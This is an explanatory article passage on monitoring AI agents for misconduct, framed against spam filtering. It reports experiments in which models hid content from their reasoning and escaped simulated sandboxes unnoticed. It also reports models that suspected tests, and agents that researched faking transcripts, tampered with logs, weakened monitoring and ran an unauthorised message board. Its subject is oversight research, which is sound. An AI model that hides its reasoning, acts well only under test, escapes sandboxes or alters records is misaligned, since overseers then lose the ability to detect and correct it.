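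The institute also asked models to leave particular things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were told to do this, the results don't measure how often they would do it unprompted. They do show that monitoring the chain of thought depends more than before on the model having no reason to hide anything.

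In another experiment, the researchers asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes, watched by a monitor that could see only the models' actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The rate was 32% for the newest model tested, which the institute identified only by the code name DERWENT.

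These percentages leave out the runs in which a model refused. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of its runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all its runs. The institute used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, probably because they left more traces.

### Models that suspect a test

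In 96% of runs in another test before release, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. 凤凰网 also reports that OpenAI's agents wrote much less reasoning when researchers told them that a monitor was watching. A model that has been told about a monitor may therefore write less reasoning for it to check, even if the model isn't hiding anything in particular.

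Test results are less reliable when a model can tell it is being tested, because it might behave well only when it suspects a test. The 96% figure is like a true positive rate for the model's detection of tests. A developer also needs the false positive rate, which is how often the model suspects a test during real work. If Mythos 5.2 rarely does so, its good conduct in tests is much weaker evidence, because it could use its suspicion to misbehave only when nobody is checking. That suspicion would help it much less if it arose almost as often during real work as in tests. A developer could estimate the false positive rate by counting how often the model mentions being tested in records of ordinary use.

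Even that count would leave out suspicions the model doesn't write down. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports such cases in Claude Opus 4.6, found with a tool that turns a model's internal state into text. One language model writes a description of that state, and a second tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training rewards both models when the rebuilt state is close to the original, so the description has to contain much of the same information.

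The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, so a plausible description can still be wrong. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, confirmed their findings about Opus 4.6 with other methods. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team said that monitors built on such tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. These monitors can still help choose which sessions to review more closely, since a wrong description then leads only to an unnecessary review.

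Like the institute, the companies have reported a decline in monitorability. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 4 Argon was less monitorable than earlier versions, and OpenAI reported a significant fall in the monitorability of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning. OpenAI's agents had also tried to tamper with records of their runs and to weaken the monitoring of internal work. They reasoned openly about this, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully altered that reasoning. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially against misconduct that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the decline will reverse on its own.

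### What developers have that email providers lack

An AI developer can log everything an agent reads, writes and does, whereas an email provider sees a spammer's messages but not how the spammer wrote them. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR had the agents' reasoning and about 1.2 million file fragments from a message board the agents had set up without permission. Rein notes that agents in recent incidents left a lot of evidence and still seemed fairly bad at concealing what they had done.

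Logs are only useful if the agents can't change them. The agents in the Hugging Face incident had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts because they believed a scoring system would read them. Henry reports that METR found successful alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. All were small, but METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. Rein argues that developers should protect the systems that record and display agents' work as carefully as their other security systems.

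A developer can also examine the model's internal state, as OpenAI does with its probes, and can run the model again, which an email provider can't do with a spammer. If an agent deletes a file it should have kept, the developer can restart the session just before the deletion, change one detail of the instructions and see whether the agent deletes the file again. A thousand such runs might show whether the deletion was an accident or a consistent response to something in the task.

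Replay also makes it possible to question the model. In experiments reported in OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), researchers asked a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had done something "sketchy", and let the monitor read the reasoning that came before the reply. This generally made misbehaviour and other properties easier to detect. The replies helped less, because the models revealed less in them than in their reasoning.

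These advantages disappear if the developer doesn't keep the model and its data available. METR could not query the main model involved in the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either. The investigators therefore had to rely mostly on what the agents had written. The published reports on the incident don't mention any study of the model's internal state.

A developer's largest advantage is being able to change the agent it monitors. Hotmail could only improve its filter and wait for spammers to respond, while OpenAI could rewrite the instructions that had encouraged its agent to get around a restriction. A developer can also change the training that produced a bad behavior. But training the model just until the alarms stop is dangerous, because it could teach the model to evade the monitor.

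### Few real cases and little room for error

Hotmail's volunteers gave it a constant supply of real spam, but AI developers have very few confirmed cases of serious misconduct. OpenAI's disclosure of six new incidents made the news in September 2026 (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

Six cases are too few to establish that a monitor is reliable. If it caught all six, the developer could be 95% confident only that its true positive rate was above 61%, assuming that the cases were independent and typical of future ones. For the developer to be equally confident that the rate was above 99%, the monitor would have to catch 299 cases without a miss.

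Developers fill the gap with artificial cases. OpenAI tests its system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current traffic and has people try to defeat the monitors. These tests can produce thousands of examples, but the results depend on how good those examples are. *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a monitor's measured miss rate can rise sharply when the test attacks are stronger.

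Unlike an email provider, a developer may also be unable to tolerate even one severe miss. If agents made 100 serious attempts at sabotage and a monitor had a 99% chance of catching each one, it would have only a 37% chance of catching them all. To raise that to 95%, the monitor would need a 99.95% chance of catching each attempt, and no developer could verify that rate with the few real cases available.

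Other safeguards reduce how much depends on the monitor. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists training for good behaviour, sandboxes and blocking dangerous actions alongside monitoring. If a sandbox stopped nine out of ten of the attempts that the monitor missed, the chance that none of the 100 attempts succeeded would rise from 37% to about 90%. That assumes the sandbox and the monitor fail independently, but an agent that can switch off its monitor, or work where the monitor isn't running, may already have escaped the sandbox.
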